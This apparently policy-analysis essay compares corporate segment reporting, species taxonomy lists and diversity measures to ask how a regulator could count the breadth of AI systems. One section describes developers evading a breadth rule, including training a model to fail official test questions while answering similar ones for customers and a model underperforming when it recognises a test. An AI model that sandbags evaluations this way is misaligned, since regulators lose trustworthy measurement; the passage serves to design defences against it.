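The total number of segments rose 27%, from 4,220 to 5,366. Of the 2,999 companies, 691 reported more segments, 44 reported fewer and 2,264 reported the same number. Berger and Hann found that segments growing past the 10% threshold could explain the increase at no more than 37 companies.

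Among the companies whose number of segments changed, almost 16 had reported too few by the new standard for every one that had reported too many. An increase is not surprising, because FASB wrote the new rule to get more segments. But SFAS 14 had left companies free to err in either direction, and those that erred had overwhelmingly done so by merging segments.

By merging segments, companies had kept some information from outsiders. Analysts' forecasts already reflected some of the new segment data before companies published it, but afterward forecasts became significantly more accurate for the companies whose number of segments had changed.

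Berger and Hann also tested whether share prices already reflected the new segment data. They simulated buying shares in companies whose restated segments implied better results than the old ones, and betting against companies whose restated segments implied worse results. They found that investors had not fully priced in the new data a year before its release. They also found some evidence that investors knew less about the bad news than about the good.

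### What the companies were hiding, and from whom

Managers might merge segments to keep competitors from seeing which ones are profitable, or to keep shareholders from seeing which ones do badly. The hidden segments should have high profits in the first case and low profits in the second.

Botosan and Stanford (2005), in *Managers' motives to withhold segment disclosures*, studied companies that had reported a single segment under SFAS 14 and began reporting several under SFAS 131. The segments these companies had hidden were profitable and operated in less competitive industries than the companies' main businesses. This is consistent with companies trying to avoid attracting competitors to those industries.

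Botosan and Stanford found that merging segments made the companies look as though they were underperforming their competitors when they weren't. They found no evidence that the companies had been hiding poor performance. Managers apparently accepted a worse public image to preserve secrecy.

Berger and Hann's results give more support to the other motive. Researchers in the 1990s had found that diversified companies traded at a discount compared with similar single-business companies, and some took this as a sign of wasteful management. Companies that SFAS 131 revealed to be diversified had a small discount before the change, which then grew to slightly more than the average for companies that had always reported several segments. The new figures also revealed transfers of resources between divisions. The more of these transfers a company had to reveal, the more it cut its actual transfers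 in the year before its first report under the new rule, perhaps because managers expected shareholders to object.

The two findings are less contradictory than they look, because a company that uses a very profitable side business to prop up a weaker division would have something to hide from both competitors and shareholders. Botosan and Stanford's evidence is more direct because they looked at the profitability of the segments that companies had hidden, while Berger and Hann infer a motive from how the market and the managers reacted.

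### The discount that became a premium

The discount depended on who defined the segments. *Diversification Discount or Premium* (Villalonga, 2004) replaced companies' own segments with business units built from a US Census Bureau database. The database records every private workplace with a payroll, except in a few sectors such as farming and railways, and gives each workplace a four-digit industry code. Villalonga counted all of a company's workplaces with the same code as one unit, so that the definition would be the same for every company.

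Her sample has 12,708 observations from 1989 to 1996, each covering one company in one year. On average, the companies reported 1.7 segments but had 7.9 business units, and one company had 133 units. Companies counted as being in a single business in 64% of the observations when classified by their own segments, but in only 21% when classified by the census codes.

To measure the discount, Villalonga divided each company's market value (including its debts) by its assets and compared the result with a benchmark. The benchmark is the average ratio for single-business companies in the same industries, weighted by the size of the company's business in each. Regrouping a company's businesses can turn a discount into a premium. In an invented example, investors value a company at 1.8 times its assets, and it reports two equal segments in industries where single-business companies average 2.2 and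 1.8. The benchmark is 2.0, so the company trades at a discount of 0.2. If the census instead divides the company into four equal units, in industries that average 2.2, 1.8, 1.2 and 1.2, the benchmark falls to 1.6 and the company trades at a premium of 0.2.

With the companies' own segments, diversified companies in Villalonga's sample traded at an average discount of 0.18, or 18 cents for each dollar of assets. With the census units, they traded at a premium of 0.28. The regrouping also changed the benchmarks, because many of the companies used as examples of a single business were really in several.

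Villalonga's premium shrank to 0.13 when she weighted the units by number of employees at the start of the period. Among purely manufacturing companies it was 0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero, whereas the segment data had shown a discount of 0.36 for those companies. An earlier study by Schoar, which used census data on manufacturing plants only, found a discount, though a smaller one than in the segment data. The premium is therefore less certain than the more basic finding that the result depends on how the units are grouped.

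It also makes Berger and Hann's finding of a growing discount harder to interpret. They too measured the discount with segment data, so part of the increase may come from the change in benchmarks.

### Why a short list doesn't prove evasion

The studies don't support the conclusion that most companies had been cheating. Three quarters of the companies in Berger and Hann's study reported the same number of segments after the rule changed, and 1,792 of the 2,335 that had reported one segment still reported one. Berger and Hann also cite a smaller study by Herrmann and Thomas, which found that about a third of 100 companies had already been defining segments in line with their internal organisation.

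Companies also had to group related products under SFAS 14, so a carmaker that treated cars and spare parts as one segment was following the rule. Villalonga cites research in which companies grouped totally unrelated businesses into one segment in only 5–10% of cases.

She offers two explanations for her result and considers both likely. One is strategic accounting, in which companies merge segments in ways that make them look like poor performers. The other is that the two sources measure different things. Suppose a company makes steel and uses nearly all of it in its own machines. It has two kinds of operation but sells to one market, so its managers could honestly call it one business. Perhaps diversifying into related businesses adds value while diversifying into unrelated ones destroys it, and segment data mostly capture the unrelated kind.

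Villalonga tested two of the innocent differences. Merging business units that supply each other left a premium of 0.31, and ignoring units below 10% of a company's size raised it to 0.50. Neither difference explains why the discount disappeared, but broader kinds of relatedness, such as shared technology or customers, still could.

One of her findings looks more suspicious, though ordinary error must explain some of it. When a company with several business units reported only one segment, that segment's industry code didn't match the company's largest unit in 81% of cases, even at the broadest level of the classification. But the companies only named their segments, and Compustat, a commercial database, assigned the codes. Among companies that were in a single business according to both sources, and so had nothing to merge, 24% of the codes still didn't match.

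### The rule after the 2023 amendment

SFAS 131 is still the basis of the US rule, now called Topic 280. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has struggled to enforce it. In 2001 Robert Bayless, chief accountant of the SEC division that reviews company filings, said that too many companies had not responded adequately, according to IAS Plus' *Implementation of a 'management approach' to segment definition* (2001). The CFA Institute (2018), an association of investment professionals, pointed to the SEC's difficulty in getting more detail from Amazon and Google.

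In 2018, FASB studied two options for tightening the categories. The first would have held companies to a practical limit of ten segments when deciding what to combine. The second would have required them to report every operating segment above the size threshold before combining the rest. Both would have produced more segments, but companies objected that they would break up natural groupings and leave a large "all other" category full of unrelated businesses. Investors had mixed views, and FASB dropped both options.

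FASB's *Improvements to Reportable Segment Disclosures* (2023) requires companies to disclose more about each segment, especially its significant expenses, but does not change how they identify or combine segments. It applies to financial years that began after 15 December 2023.

About a third of US public companies report a single segment. The old accounting standard didn't say whether they had to make most of the segment disclosures, but the new one requires them to. FASB expects this to weaken the incentive to merge everything into one segment.

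Christine Botosan, co-author of the 2005 study of hidden segments, was the only one of the seven board members to vote against the amendment. She argued that investors had asked for finer segments and wouldn't get them, and that the rule still gave companies too much discretion. Her dissent shows that a weakness of tying categories to internal management is that companies can change the internal reports. Some companies and audit firms acknowledged during FASB's consultations that this might happen.

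SEC staff are still checking how companies apply the amendment, according to Ideagen's *Segment reporting tops the SEC's agenda for the first time*. Segments came up in 23% of the SEC's comment-letter exchanges with companies in 2021, up from 7% in 2018. Staff use these letters to ask questions, and receiving one doesn't mean a company broke the rule.

### How much of this applies to AI

The accounting record supports the guess that AI developers would regroup domains if they benefited from it. Under SFAS 14, hundreds of companies reported fewer segments than their own managers used. They could do this by merging segments, without falsifying any figures. Merging domains is likewise one option for an AI developer that wants to look narrow.

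AI developers could have a much stronger incentive to regroup domains than companies had to regroup segments, at least for systems near a breadth threshold. A company that reports an extra segment reveals information to competitors and shareholders, but it can carry on with its business. An extra domain could make an AI developer strictly liable or require it to get a regulator's approval before training, so the 23% of companies that revealed more segments is not a forecast for AI.

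The companies Botosan and Stanford studied hid their best segments even though they had a reason to look profitable. AI developers have a comparable reason to show their strengths, because they want to impress customers, but this may do less than expected to stop them from hiding their strongest domains.

Accounting has safeguards that a breadth count lacks. Companies have to reconcile their segments' revenues with the total for the whole company, so the revenue of a business that isn't listed separately is still counted. The 10% test measures every segment in dollars and sets the size below which a segment doesn't have to be reported separately. Domains of ability have no common unit, so a regulator would have no comparable way to tell whether touch or long-term memory storage is large enough to count, or whether a list has left something out.

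A regulator could follow the approach of SFAS 131 and require a developer to report on the domains its own staff use to track a model's progress. This would discourage the developer from choosing groupings for convenience, because it would have to manage its work with them too. But it would also make developers harder to compare, which was the main criticism of SFAS 131. Investors can allow for differences between companies, but a threshold applies the same number to every developer, so two developers with identical models could fall on opposite sides of it because their research teams were organised differently.

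FASB's latest approach is to require the same disclosures from companies with one segment as from those with several. An AI rule could likewise require developers of supposedly narrow systems to publish the same detailed test results as everyone else. The approach can't work for the rule's restrictions, because if they were identical for narrow and general systems, nobody would have a reason to regroup domains, but the rule would no longer distinguish between the two.

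Villalonga could check the segments companies reported only because the Census Bureau had classified their workplaces independently of how the companies wanted to present themselves. An AI regulator would likewise need a list of domains written by someone with no stake in the result. Even with an independent classification, Villalonga's count of each company's businesses depended on how broadly she grouped the workplaces. Using the first two digits of their industry codes instead of all four would have given the same companies fewer businesses.

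## A fixed official list: lessons from species lists

Conservation biologists work with official lists. The US Endangered Species Act and many treaties protect wildlife mostly species by species, so a population's legal status can depend on whether biologists classify it as a separate species. Biologists disagree about how to decide that, and in 2017 they began arguing about who should have the final say. A regulator that wrote its own list of AI domains and required every developer to use it would face both disagreements.

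### One bird or three

Under the biological species concept, populations belong to the same species if they interbreed, or could if they met. Under the phylogenetic species concept, a species is the smallest group that shares a common ancestry and differs consistently from other groups, even if only in feather colour. The phylogenetic concept usually gives more species, because populations can differ consistently and still be able to interbreed.

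Suppose a bird lives on three islands, with 900 adults on each, and its throat is a different colour on each island. If the birds could interbreed, they are one species with 2,700 adults under the biological concept, but three species with 900 adults each under the phylogenetic concept. The International Union for Conservation of Nature's Red List of threatened species classes any species with fewer than 1,000 mature individuals as vulnerable or worse. On this criterion, two biologists who counted the same birds would report no threatened species if they used the biological concept and three if they used the phylogenetic one.

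Agapow, Bininda-Emonds and colleagues (2004), in *The impact of species concept on biodiversity studies*, measured how the choice of species concept changes the number of species counted. They searched the literature for groups of organisms that biologists had classified under both a phylogenetic concept and another concept. The phylogenetic surveys found 48% more species, with smaller populations and ranges. If the number of organisms stays the same, a 48% rise in species leaves the average species with about a third fewer members. Agapow and colleagues projected that the cost of recovering every species then listed under the Endangered Species Act could rise from $4.6 billion to $7.6 billion.

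The 48% may overstate the effect on wildlife as a whole, because biologists are probably more likely to classify a group both ways when they expect the definitions to disagree. Spending also doesn't closely follow the number of species. Thomson, Pyle and colleagues (2018), in *Taxonomy based on science is necessary for global conservation*, note that fish make up 11% of the species protected under the Act but receive 61% of the government funding.

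A population can lose its legal protection when biologists split its species in two, because the law may name only the original species. Thomson and colleagues cite a review by Morrison and others, which found that changes in taxonomy had no consistent effect on conservation, although splitting may tend to increase protection.

Isaac, Mallet and Mace (2004) gave the name "taxonomic inflation" to increases in species counts that come from promoting known subspecies to species rather than from new discoveries. *Implications of changing species definitions for conservation purposes* adds that the promoted species inevitably have smaller populations and ranges than the species they came from, which means many more of them meet the Red List's criteria.

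Isaac and his colleagues also warned that the inflation is uneven because biologists reclassify some groups more than others, particularly groups that are charismatic, rare or easy to study. This makes comparisons between groups unreliable. A list of AI domains could easily have the same bias. Researchers have written thousands of tests of language but few of social interaction, so a regulator who built a list from existing tests would probably split language into many domains and count social interaction as one. Chatbots would then look broader than social robots, partly because more people had studied chatbots.

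### Who should own the list

Garnett and Christidis (2017), in *Taxonomy anarchy hampers conservation*, argued that the classification of complex organisms was in chaos. They wanted the International Union of Biological Sciences (IUBS), an association of scientific organisations, to create a process that would "restrict the freedom of taxonomic action". Subcommittees would check whether papers on classification complied with the rules. Garnett and Christidis believed that the lack of such governance was undermining efforts to protect biodiversity, costing society money and damaging the credibility of science.

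Many taxonomists objected. In *Taxonomy is not beholden to its dependencies*, Jackson, Scherz and Zona (2017) called taxonomy an independent science and rejected the premise that it is a service in need of governance. Thomson, Pyle and well over 100 other scientists argued in a reply that a species is a hypothesis, which other researchers should be free to accept or reject as new evidence comes in, and that scientists in no other field would let a committee restrict their hypotheses.

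They also expected political trouble. Whoever supervised the list could lump or split species to serve an economic or political agenda, because the decision would affect where money went. Conservation groups, traders, politicians, and companies looking for useful compounds in wild organisms would all have reasons to pressure the committee.

The practical objections were about the amount of work. Biologists describe around 18,000 new species a year, and Thomson and colleagues asked who would review them all, who would pay, and how often the approved list would change. Biology's existing rulebook for naming animals has 90 articles with more than 600 subsections, and it is designed to leave the boundaries of species to researchers. Thomson and colleagues thought a rulebook for boundaries would have to be far more complicated.

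They preferred to change the law. A statute could cite a particular published description of each species it protects, so that the law's meaning would stay clear if biologists later moved a species' boundary. Similarly, CITES, the treaty on international trade in endangered species, already adopts standard reference works that define the species it covers, and periodically replaces them as the scientific consensus changes.

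Some of the opponents later worked together on a compromise. Garnett, Christidis and colleagues (2020), in *Principles for creating a single authoritative list of the world's species*, proposed ten principles for running such a list. Six of the paper's 19 authors had signed the 2018 reply, including Thomson and Pyle. Another author, Kevin Thiele, had warned in 2002 that a system of official approval could lead to authoritarianism.

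The principles allow for one authoritative list, but Garnett and colleagues say that its governance must not constrain academic freedom. They also want every decision about the list's contents to be transparent. Different kinds of organism may need different criteria, though these should be consistent where possible. IUBS's *Ten principles for taxonomy* calls for traceable contents and archived versions, so that the list can keep changing while people who need stability cite an old edition. Ornithologists, who had maintained competing checklists of the world's birds for years, have since agreed on one shared list, AviList, which they released in 2025.

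### What changes when the list is of AI domains

An AI regulator could avoid the objection about academic freedom by controlling only the list that the law uses and leaving psychologists and computer scientists to divide up abilities however they like. It would gain nothing by restricting what researchers publish.

The political objection is harder to avoid and may be more serious for AI than for wildlife. A committee deciding whether to split a species usually hears from both sides. But if a breadth rule restricts general AI systems, every large developer benefits from a list that makes those systems look narrow. Makers of narrow products might argue for the opposite, but they would have less at stake. Consumer groups and academics could also oppose the large developers if they had the time and expertise to follow technical debates, such as whether speech and language are separate domains.

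A single official list also gives developers more reason to lobby. A developer that persuades the regulator to merge reading and writing with mathematics changes the result for everybody, whereas regrouping its own domains changes only one result. Aguirre's proposal would be especially exposed to this lobbying because it leaves the detailed definitions to standards that company consortia would help to develop.

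Existing lists give some idea of the alternatives:

| List | Entries | Owner | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| O\*NET task statements | 18,838 | US Department of Labor | The department updates the database, which once had about 19,500 |
| CHC broad abilities | 16 in McGrew's version | Nobody | Psychologists publish new versions |
| Burden and colleagues' domains | 4 or 6 | No official owner | The authors wanted the test to stay relevant for about two years |
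| AI Capability Indicators | 9 | OECD | The OECD plans regular updates with expert review |

Only the last of these came from a public body that set out to compare AI with the full range of human abilities. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, released the indicators in June 2025. Five of the nine domains are mainly mental: language, creativity, problem solving, critical thinking (with metacognition), and knowledge (with learning and memory). The other four are social interaction, vision, manipulation (handling objects), and robotic intelligence (coordinating these abilities to act independently). Each domain has a scale from level 1 (problems AI has already solved) to level 5 (full human equivalence).

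According to OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, the list contains abilities instead of tasks because there are far fewer basic abilities. A modern economy has thousands or tens of thousands of distinct tasks, most of which require several abilities at once. The European Commission's conclusion that a precise list of tasks was not feasible therefore doesn't rule out a list of abilities.

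The OECD has a reasonable claim to be a neutral owner, because it doesn't sell AI models or enforce laws against the companies that do. It spent five years on the project, and it reports that 32 experts wrote the chapters of the technical report and another 25 reviewed them. But its member governments may still want their own countries' companies to do well, and that could influence an organisation that depends on its members.

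### What nine domains leave unsettled

Even with careful preparation, the OECD's experts had to decide what to count as a domain. The OECD says they also drafted an indicator for consciousness but left it out of the release. Including it would have brought the list to ten domains and changed the denominator of every breadth share.

Several of the domains overlap. The language scale covers a system's ability to use knowledge, reason and learn, although there are separate domains for problem solving and for knowledge, learning and memory. Social interaction also includes language and problem solving, and robotic intelligence draws on nearly all the other domains. Poor reasoning alone could therefore put a system below the pass mark in several domains. The OECD lists overlapping capabilities among the issues it still has to address.

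The choice of domains also limits how broad a chatbot can look. Manipulation and robotic intelligence require a machine that moves, and full marks for social interaction require one that meets people in person over a long period. A program without a body could therefore reach level 5 in at most six of the nine domains, or 67%. It could get full marks in all ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues' framework, which leaves out movement and touch. If a rule restricted systems that reached the top level in at least three quarters of the domains, the best possible chatbot would count as narrow on the nine-domain list and general on the ten-domain list.

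A single domain can also contain a disagreement of this kind. The OECD places chatbots at level 3 in problem solving for handling problems in everyday language, but closer to level 1 for the kinds of problem they can solve reliably. If the pass mark were level 2 and the two skills were scored separately, chatbots would pass one and fail the other, whereas scoring them together would require someone to decide which skill matters more.

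None of this is a serious defect for the OECD's purposes, which are to explain the state of AI to governments and compare it with the demands of different jobs. The scales describe the capabilities of the best available technology rather than those of any single system. A regulator would need tests it could run on each model. The OECD acknowledges that many domains lack adequate tests, and it plans to start developing some in 2027.

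### How often to revise it

The OECD's experience also shows how quickly an assessment can become outdated. The experts fixed their ratings of AI in November 2024, about seven months before the indicators came out and nine months before GPT-5. The OECD planned its first update for the beginning of 2026. Early that year, the OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* still described the indicators as a beta version and asked for help keeping them current.

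The ratings became outdated much faster than the domains. The OECD expects its framework to last because human abilities change slowly, and its later work on jobs also maps AI capabilities across nine domains. A regulator could therefore update the tests every few months but the domains only every two or three years.

Fixed dates for revising the domains would also limit self-interested lobbying. If the regulator could change the list at any time, a developer whose model had just crossed the threshold would immediately lobby to merge domains. With a schedule, the next revision might be two years away, and the regulator could require proposals before anyone had tested the models they would affect. If a new ability appeared between revisions, developers could report their results on it, but these would not yet count towards the threshold.

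The law would also have to specify which version of the list applies. If it cited a dated edition, as Thomson and colleagues suggest for species, developers would know which list applied to them, but legislators would have to act each time the list changed. If it cited the current edition, the list would stay up to date, but the committee that maintained it could bring companies under the law or release them from it without a legislative vote. CITES takes a middle approach, adopting each new reference through the treaty's own decision-making process. Similarly, experts could draft the AI list and elected officials could approve each edition.

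### Comparing results before and after a revision

Whenever the list changes, people will ask whether a model has become broader or only the domain boundaries have moved. Thomson and colleagues recommend tracking changes in the boundaries of species as well as their names, so that readers can tell what an old name covered. An AI regulator could publish a conversion table with each new edition of the list, showing which domains it kept, merged or split, and which it redrew too much to compare fairly.

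Such a table works better for merging domains than for splitting them, because anyone can calculate a merged domain's score from the scores and weights of its parts, but a whole domain's score doesn't show how its parts did. For example, GPT-5 fails both memory storage and visual processing, but when an examiner splits them, only visual processing contains any passes, which a table of the original failures couldn't predict. The regulator would therefore have to keep the score for every question, along with the model's answers in case the marking rules later changed.

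With those records, it could rescore older systems each time it revised the list, much as American companies had to restate earlier years when a segment's definition changed. It would publish each system's results under the old and new editions and name the systems whose status had changed.

Rescoring would sometimes embarrass the regulator by changing a system's status when its answers hadn't changed. For example, if a rule restricts systems that pass more than half of the domains, merging the two long-term memory domains would make GPT-5 count as general. Raising the threshold wouldn't always fix this, because merging domains can also reverse the ranking of two systems. The regulator would have to decide openly whether GPT-5 should have counted as general all along, and a fair transition would give its developer time to comply.

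New domains cause a different problem, because the old records contain no results for them. The regulator would have to test the older models again, and developers may have withdrawn some of them by then. To prevent this, the regulator could require developers to keep a working copy of any model close to the threshold. Without a working copy, the conversion table would have to leave the model's results blank, which is better than assuming that it would have failed.

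### Training around the boundaries

A fixed list stops developers from regrouping domains, but developers can also see from it exactly what to avoid. GPT-5 passes five of the ten broad abilities, including auditory processing, where it scores six out of ten. If the rule applied to models that pass half the domains, a developer could escape it by making the model worse at auditory processing, so that it lost two points there. The total score would fall only from 57 to 55.

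This is still an improvement for the regulator, because regrouping has no downside for a developer and leaves the model unchanged, whereas this method makes the product at least a little worse. The developer might try to recover the loss by selling the missing ability as a separate program that customers could connect to the model. A regulator would therefore need to test products in the combinations people actually use, or it would count the parts as separate narrow systems even when they work together as a broad one.

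A dishonest developer might also evade a rule that restricts breadth by training a model to fail the official test questions but still answer similar ones for customers. Keeping the scored questions secret and replacing them regularly would make this harder. The regulator would still publish the domains, the scoring rules and some sample questions. A model that could recognise an official test might still underperform on it, so inspectors would also have to compare its scores with its performance in ordinary use.

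Keeping the questions secret makes the domains harder to check, because outsiders can't tell whether a domain called "general knowledge" tests history or mostly chemistry. The regulator could show the questions to independent reviewers under a confidentiality agreement, and publish each set once it was no longer in use. Critics could also use those old questions to show that a committee had slowly narrowed a domain to suit the industry.

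### An arbitrary choice with a stamp on it

A fixed list can make decisions consistent without making them right. Two officials who use the same list, tests and threshold should reach the same answer about a model, which matters a lot to the company involved. But GPT-5 passes from 36% to 77% of the domains, depending on which branches of a single published tree someone chooses to split. Making one list official gives legal force to one result in that range.

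An arbitrary rule works for choosing which side of the road to drive on, because everyone follows the same rule and nobody is worse off on the left. An arbitrary list of domains is harder to justify, because one developer may need permission under it to train its next model while another does not. A company that loses by the choice will want to know why the regulator counted two kinds of memory, and citing the list doesn't explain that.

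The regulator could do better by choosing domains that fit the purpose of the rule. For instance, if it worries that general systems develop unexpected abilities, it could separate domains where success in one is weak evidence of success in the other. It could also score existing systems on several plausible lists before adopting one, and publish the results. If nearly every system had the same status on all the lists, the choice would do little harm. If many systems changed status, the regulator would at least know that its threshold was badly placed.

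The count itself could also be improved. A simple count treats the nine domains in the OECD's list as equally separate, even when several of them depend on the same ability. Revising the list every two years won't fix that unless the people revising it have some way to measure how alike two domains are.

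## Counts that allow for hierarchy and similarity

A regulator can correct for some overlap without measuring how similar two domains are if its taxonomy has levels. It gives each main branch a fixed weight, and when someone splits a branch, the parts share that weight. If language has 10% of the total weight and someone splits it into 20 languages, each language gets 0.5% and language as a whole still has 10%.

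### What fixed branch weights protect

When every domain on a list counted equally, a developer who chose which branches of Hendrycks and colleagues' tree to split could make GPT-5's average as low as 36% or as high as 78%. Fixed weights prevent this. If each of the ten branches keeps its 10 points, and the parts keep the points that Hendrycks and colleagues gave them, GPT-5 averages 57% on all 1,024 lists, because a branch adds the same amount to the total whether or not it is split.

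The share of domains passed is harder to protect from splitting. Suppose each branch carries 10% of the weight, divided equally among its narrow abilities if a developer splits it. GPT-5's share can then be anything from 42% to 68%, compared with 36% to 77% without the weights. Splitting memory storage was the easiest way to avoid a rule that restricts systems at 50%, but it no longer changes the share, because the three failed abilities together carry the same 10% as the single failed branch.

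If the developer instead splits on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5's share drops from 50% to 48%. GPT-5 passes the whole domain and gets the full 10%, but it passes only four of the five parts, which give it 8%. Its share falls below half on 176 of the 1,024 lists, compared with 115 under equal weights. The extremes are closer together than under equal weights, but splitting a domain can still change the share because each domain or part counts as either a full pass or a failure.

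Fixed weights also don't correct for splits at the top of the tree. If a list has *m* equally weighted top-level branches and someone divides one of them into *r*, that area's total weight rises from 1/*m* to *r* ÷ (*m* + *r* − 1). With ten branches, splitting one into three raises its weight from 10% to 25%. Long-term memory gained weight in the same way when Hendrycks and colleagues gave it two branches. The taxonomy's designers still have to justify the top-level branches, although arguments about the lower levels matter less.

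### Bread, cheese and tractors

Economists have a measure that separates the two kinds of splitting. They wanted to distinguish a company that sells bread and cheese from one that sells bread and tractors. In 1979, Jacquemin and Berry applied a measure called entropy to corporate diversification, and compared it with an older index on 460 of the largest US manufacturers. If *p*ᵢ is the fraction of a company's sales that comes from product *i*, its entropy is

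Σ *p*ᵢ ln(1/*p*ᵢ).

The result is zero for a company with one product, and rises as sales spread over more products.

Entropy divides exactly into two parts. The between-group part is the entropy of sales across whole groups of products, such as food and machinery. The within-group part is the average entropy inside the groups, weighted by each group's share of sales. If a company gets 30% of its sales from bread, 30% from cheese and 40% from tractors, the between-group part is calculated from shares of 60% for food and 40% for machinery, and the within-group part uses those same shares as weights.

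| Grouping | Between groups | Within groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food (bread, cheese) and machinery (tractors) | 0.67 | 0.42 | 1.09 |
| Same groups, with bread split equally into white and brown | 0.67 | 0.62 | 1.30 |
| Bread, cheese and tractors each in their own group | 1.09 | 0 | 1.09 |

Splitting bread raises the total, and the whole increase is within the food group. Redrawing the groups doesn't change the total but moves all of it into the between-group part.

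Raising *e* to the power of the entropy, 1.09, gives 2.97, so the company is about as diversified as one with three equal products. Converting the two parts of the entropy in the same way gives 1.96 groups and 1.52 products per group, which multiply to about 2.97.

The same arithmetic applies to Gato's 604 tasks, which fall into 12 families. If each task has equal weight, the effective number of families is between 5.4 and 5.8, depending on how 24 of the tasks divide among the five smallest families. This is about half the plain count because the tasks are spread unevenly across the families.

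Separating the two parts has proved useful in business research. According to *Diversification strategy, profit performance and the entropy measure* (1985), several earlier studies using diversification indices had found no significant link between diversification and performance. Using Jacquemin and Berry's measure, the 1985 study found that profits grew significantly faster at companies with mostly related businesses than at those with mostly unrelated ones. A later comparison of measures, *An Empirical Evaluation of the Equivalence of Categorical and Continuous Measures* (1994), found that Jacquemin and Berry's was the most effective at distinguishing the two kinds of company.

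The between-group part would be the better measure of AI breadth, because a developer can't change it by splitting domains within a group. The developer can still change it by persuading someone that related domains, such as bread and cheese, belong in different groups.

### Discounting domains that are alike

A tree puts two domains either in the same group or in different groups. Leinster and Cobbold (2012), in *Measuring diversity*, allow any degree of similarity. They wrote for ecologists, whose usual measures rate six species of barnacle as no less diverse than six very different species.

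Their method needs a weight *p*ᵢ for each species, with the weights adding up to 1, and a similarity *Z*ᵢⱼ for each pair, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). For domains of AI ability, it works in three steps:

1. Calculate how ordinary each domain is, by adding up its similarity to every domain on the list, itself included, multiplied by their weights: (*Zp*)ᵢ = Σⱼ *Z*ᵢⱼ *p*ⱼ.
2. Choose a number *q*, called the order, which sets how much the result depends on the domains with the most weight. At *q* = 0 a small domain can matter as much as a large one.
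3. Combine the results as *D* = (Σ *p*ᵢ (*Zp*)ᵢ^(*q*−1))^(1/(1−*q*)), leaving out any domain with zero weight. At *q* = 1, where the formula breaks down, use its limit.

The answer is an **effective number of domains**. Five equally weighted domains with nothing in common give exactly five, whatever the order. The formula is simplest at order 2, where it becomes

*D* = 1 ÷ Σ *p*ᵢ *p*ⱼ *Z*ᵢⱼ.

The sum is the average similarity of two domains picked at random according to their weights, and a more varied list has a lower average.

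Suppose three domains have equal weight, two of them have a similarity of 0.9, and the third is unrelated to either. The sum has nine terms, made up of three 1s, two 0.9s and four 0s, each multiplied by 1/9. The total is 4.8/9, so the effective number is 9 ÷ 4.8 = 1.875. If the similar pair is merged and its weights are added, the new weights are 2/3 and 1/3, and the effective number is 1 ÷ (4/9 + 1/9) = 1.8. The merge reduces a plain count by a third, from three to two, but reduces the effective number by 4%.

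Leinster and Cobbold prove that merging two identical species never changes the effective number, so merging nearly identical ones changes it very little. They illustrate this with three unrelated species that make up 10%, 30% and 60% of a community. A biologist then divides the largest into two equally abundant species. At order 2, the effective number rises from 2.17 to 3.57 if the new species count as unrelated, but only to 2.26 if their similarity is 0.9.

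### When each new domain brings its own weight

This protection depends on the weights as well as the similarities. When a biologist splits a species in two, the same animals are divided between the new species, so their total stays the same. Domains have no animals to count, so someone has to assign the weights. If the examiner gives every domain equal weight, the two parts of a split domain together get twice the weight of any other domain.

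Suppose a list starts with two unrelated domains, language and navigation, and someone splits language into parts that are 0.9 similar to each other.

| Parts of language | Plain count | Order 2, parts share language's weight | Order 2, every domain weighted equally | Order 0, either weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.05 | 1.88 | 2.05 |
| 10 | 11 | 2.09 | 1.32 | 2.10 |
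| 100 | 101 | 2.10 | 1.13 | 2.11 |

With equal weights, splitting language wrongly lowers the measure at order 2, whereas it inflates a plain count. Each split gives language a larger share of the total weight, so a system that passes everything looks narrower. Splitting language into two identical parts, for example, would lower the effective number from 2 to 1.8. This would help a developer who wanted to avoid a rule that applies to broad systems.

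Order 0 does better because, in this example, language's total weight cancels out of its formula, Σ *p*ᵢ ÷ (*Zp*)ᵢ, so it doesn't matter how the examiner sets that weight. Even 100 parts add only 0.11 to the effective number. Order 0 can depend on the weights when similarities form a more complicated pattern.

Order 0 also behaves more sensibly when a system gains or loses an ability. GPT-5 passes five broad abilities. Suppose that general knowledge, mathematics, and reading and writing have a similarity of 0.5 to one another, because all three are acquired knowledge, and that reasoning and auditory processing are unrelated to anything else. If the passed domains have equal weights, GPT-5's effective number of passes is 3.13 at order 2 and 3.5 at order 0. If GPT-5 had failed reading and writing, the order 2 count would rise to 3.2, making the model look broader even though it passed one fewer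 ability. The order 0 count would fall to 3.33.

Ecologists can accept this at order 2, because a forest overrun by one kind of butterfly is less varied. But a rule about AI breadth shouldn't count a new ability as a loss. With order 0, merging mathematics with reading and writing would lower GPT-5's effective number from 3.5 to about 3.3, while the plain count would drop from five to four.

### Ratings that ignore duplicate tests

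*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposed Nash averaging, which is meant to make duplicates harmless without anyone having to specify how similar the tests are. It is based on a game in which one player picks AI systems to get high scores and the other picks tests to get low ones. Both can spread their choices over several options. At equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing its mix. A system's rating is its average score, weighted by the test player's equilibrium mix.

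Suppose system X scores 80 in translation and 30 in chess, while Y scores 40 and 60. X has the higher plain average, 55 to 50. If someone adds a second chess test with the same results, Y moves ahead, 53 to 47. Under Nash averaging with the original two tests, the test player puts 3/7 of its weight on translation and 4/7 on chess, and both systems get 51.4. Adding the second chess test leaves these ratings unchanged because it duplicates the first. The two chess tests split the 4/7 equally, since the method chooses the most evenly spread equilibrium when there are several.

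The method has some appeal as a measure of breadth, because the test player looks for weaknesses. A third system that scored 52 in both domains would tie with X for first place, despite having a lower plain average. When Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to 20 agents, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari games, the human tied for first place. They concluded that AI agents had appeared better than humans because the collection contained too many games that suit AI.

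But the test player can be too selective. In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) ran Nash averaging on eight Atari agents, and it put weight on only four of the 54 games. When they added a human and an agent that plays at random, it again put weight on four games, but only Breakout was in both sets. On AgentBench, a collection of eight tasks for language models, it put 86.5% of the weight on web shopping, the only task in which GPT-4 didn't come first, and the rest on one other task. As a result, GPT-4 tied with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

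Lanctot and colleagues also object to ignoring copies of a task, because this leaves an evaluator no way to indicate that one task matters more than another. They prefer to treat each task as a voter that ranks the systems. Some of their voting rules resist copies of a system, but a copied task gets a second vote, so those rules wouldn't stop a developer from splitting domains.

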